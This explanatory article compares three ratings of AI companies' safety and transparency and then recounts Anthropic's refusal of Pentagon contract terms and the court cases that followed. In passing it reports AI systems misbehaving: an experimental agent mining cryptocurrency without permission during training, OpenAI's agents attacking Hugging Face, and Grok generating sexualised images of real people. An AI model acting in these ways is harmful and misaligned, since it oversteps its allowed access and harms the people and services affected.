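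| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safety practices in general | Written safety frameworks | Public information about models |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Method | Experts give letter grades in six domains | Researchers score 65 weighted criteria | Researchers award up to 100 points |
| Highest | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 |
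| Lowest | Mistral, 0.33 | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 each |

The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and the researchers made some of the others stricter. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was still among the top three.

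### Why the rankings differ

Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index, but SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google 20%. SaferAI attributes the different ranking to its own focus on explicit commitments. In its framework, Meta describes specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe and makes firmer promises about monitoring after release, whereas Google relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI gives no credit for Google's published research or system cards, which help Google in the broader index.

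The one-point gap is too small to show that Meta's framework is better than Google's, because a different judgement on a few criteria could reverse it. The comparison does show that much of Google's lead over Meta in the AI Safety Index comes from what Google does rather than what it has promised to do. Those practices could be good for safety today, but Google could stop them without breaking a promise.

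DeepSeek's results differ more sharply between graders. It fails the AI Safety Index but is in the middle group of the transparency index, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A company can earn transparency points by publishing a model's weights or explaining how it trained the model, even if it has done little safety work, so IBM's 95 doesn't prove that the company is unusually cautious. The Future of Life Institute didn't grade IBM, because it chooses companies mainly for how capable their models are.

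Anthropic shows the reverse pattern. The institute's reviewers gave it a B+ for information sharing, but Wan and colleagues gave it at most 3 of the 34 points for information about the data, computing power and other resources behind its model. Anthropic is fairly open about how its models should behave and what its safety tests found, but very secretive about how it makes them. The first kind of information is more useful for judging whether a deployment was careful, though details of the training data would help outsiders check the tests.

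### How much the grades depend on what companies say

All three graders rely heavily on company statements. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft because companies rarely disclose this. SaferAI takes written promises at face value, though its researchers note that xAI released Grok 4 without the model card that xAI's framework had led people to expect.

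The five companies that answered the institute's survey are the five with the highest grades. This is probably partly because more careful companies are more willing to answer, and partly because their answers gave the reviewers more to praise. Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing.

After companies received their initial scores on the transparency index, they corrected or added to their disclosures, and the average score rose by almost ten points. The companies hadn't changed their models in response. The new information was useful to the public, so it deserved points in an index of transparency, but those points would be misleading in an index of safety.

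Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI told the institute that external testing of a model had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers criticised this, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before staff use a model widely. No other company had disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, so outsiders could not tell whether the others did better.

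The graders differ in how far outsiders can check their judgement. SaferAI publishes its reasons for all 780 scores. For the transparency index, two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and some of the reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest because it helped the technology company G42 write its framework and then ranked it third. It disclosed this, and readers can examine the reasons for G42's scores.

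### Benchmarks, advocacy and open models

Safety benchmarks are sets of standard questions or scenarios, and the institute calls good results on them a minimum. A model could refuse every dangerous request in a benchmark and still encourage a distressed user over weeks of conversation, so the reviewers also considered incidents. They credited Alibaba Cloud for better benchmark results than they had expected and for properly handling an experimental agent that had started mining cryptocurrency without permission during training. xAI failed this domain after reports that its Grok model had produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a large scale.

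Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Outside reviewers assign the grades, but the institute chose the reviewers and the questions. One indicator credits companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe, though a company could reject that policy and still be careful with its current products.

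This probably affects how high the grades are more than the order of the companies. SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, which makes the order at the top fairly believable, although the two rankings aren't fully independent because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators to assess safety frameworks. People with different views of future AI could reasonably disagree about how far a C+ falls short of adequate safety.

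Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, because businesses that download them can add their own safeguards. The objection has some merit, since one indicator scores developers on whether they prevent users from removing safeguards through further training, which is almost impossible once the weights are public. But this explains only a small part of Mistral's grade. The company could publish a safety framework and a whistleblower policy without closing its models. It was also near the bottom of the transparency index, where developers of open models tended to do better than others.

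The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence six days before Anthropic released Fable 5 and more than a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's C therefore reflects neither the attack nor the company's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

The 2026 index added an indicator for military use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had once banned military uses of their technology, but gradually changed their policies and began seeking defence work.

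In November 2024, Anthropic announced it would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to give up two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human judgement.

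In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon had never before applied this label to an American company. It ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. The National Security Agency nevertheless used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Two days after Amodei's refusal, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Critics said the terms left ample room for mass surveillance, so OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It said that existing law, the contract and its own technical safeguards would keep its models out of autonomous weapons. In May it was among several companies that agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

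OpenAI and Anthropic described similar limits, but only Anthropic gave up a contract to keep them, which is stronger evidence of restraint. OpenAI could reply that staying involved let it keep some influence over how the military uses AI, though outsiders can't see whether it has used that influence.

### Criticism of Anthropic's remaining military work

Anthropic's two exceptions still allow many military uses, including help with choosing targets. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude, as part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, may have had a role in targeting a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February. According to the institute's evidence, 175 to 180 people were killed, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that the military used Claude in the attack. The American military was still investigating when the institute collected its evidence.

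Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the reported use would not have broken Anthropic's rules because a person made the final decision. If so, the rules are narrower than many people would expect from a company known for caution. His answer also suggests that Anthropic has trouble seeing how its model is used inside a classified system, which would make any limit hard to enforce.

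The reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", and the institute recommended stronger safeguards for military use. But according to the institute, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case. xAI and Mistral were also pursuing defence contracts, and Mistral's chief executive had said that decisions about how customers use its models "are not our business". Anthropic's limits and the reports about Minab gave reviewers more to discuss, but applying an indicator to only one of the nine companies makes the comparison unfair.

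### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon had acted under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each decision in a separate court. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and permanently blocked the decision before that court. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge called it "unlawful retaliation".

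On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other decision by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The majority therefore didn't need to find that Anthropic had hostile intentions. It also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety.

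The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon said people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this concern reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought FASCSA also required malicious intent.

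Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in mid-November that Anthropic had challenged the ruling. Unless the challenge succeeds, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic's products from defence contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. An AI company that wants to limit military use of its models therefore risks losing both its own defence contracts and sales to other defence contractors.
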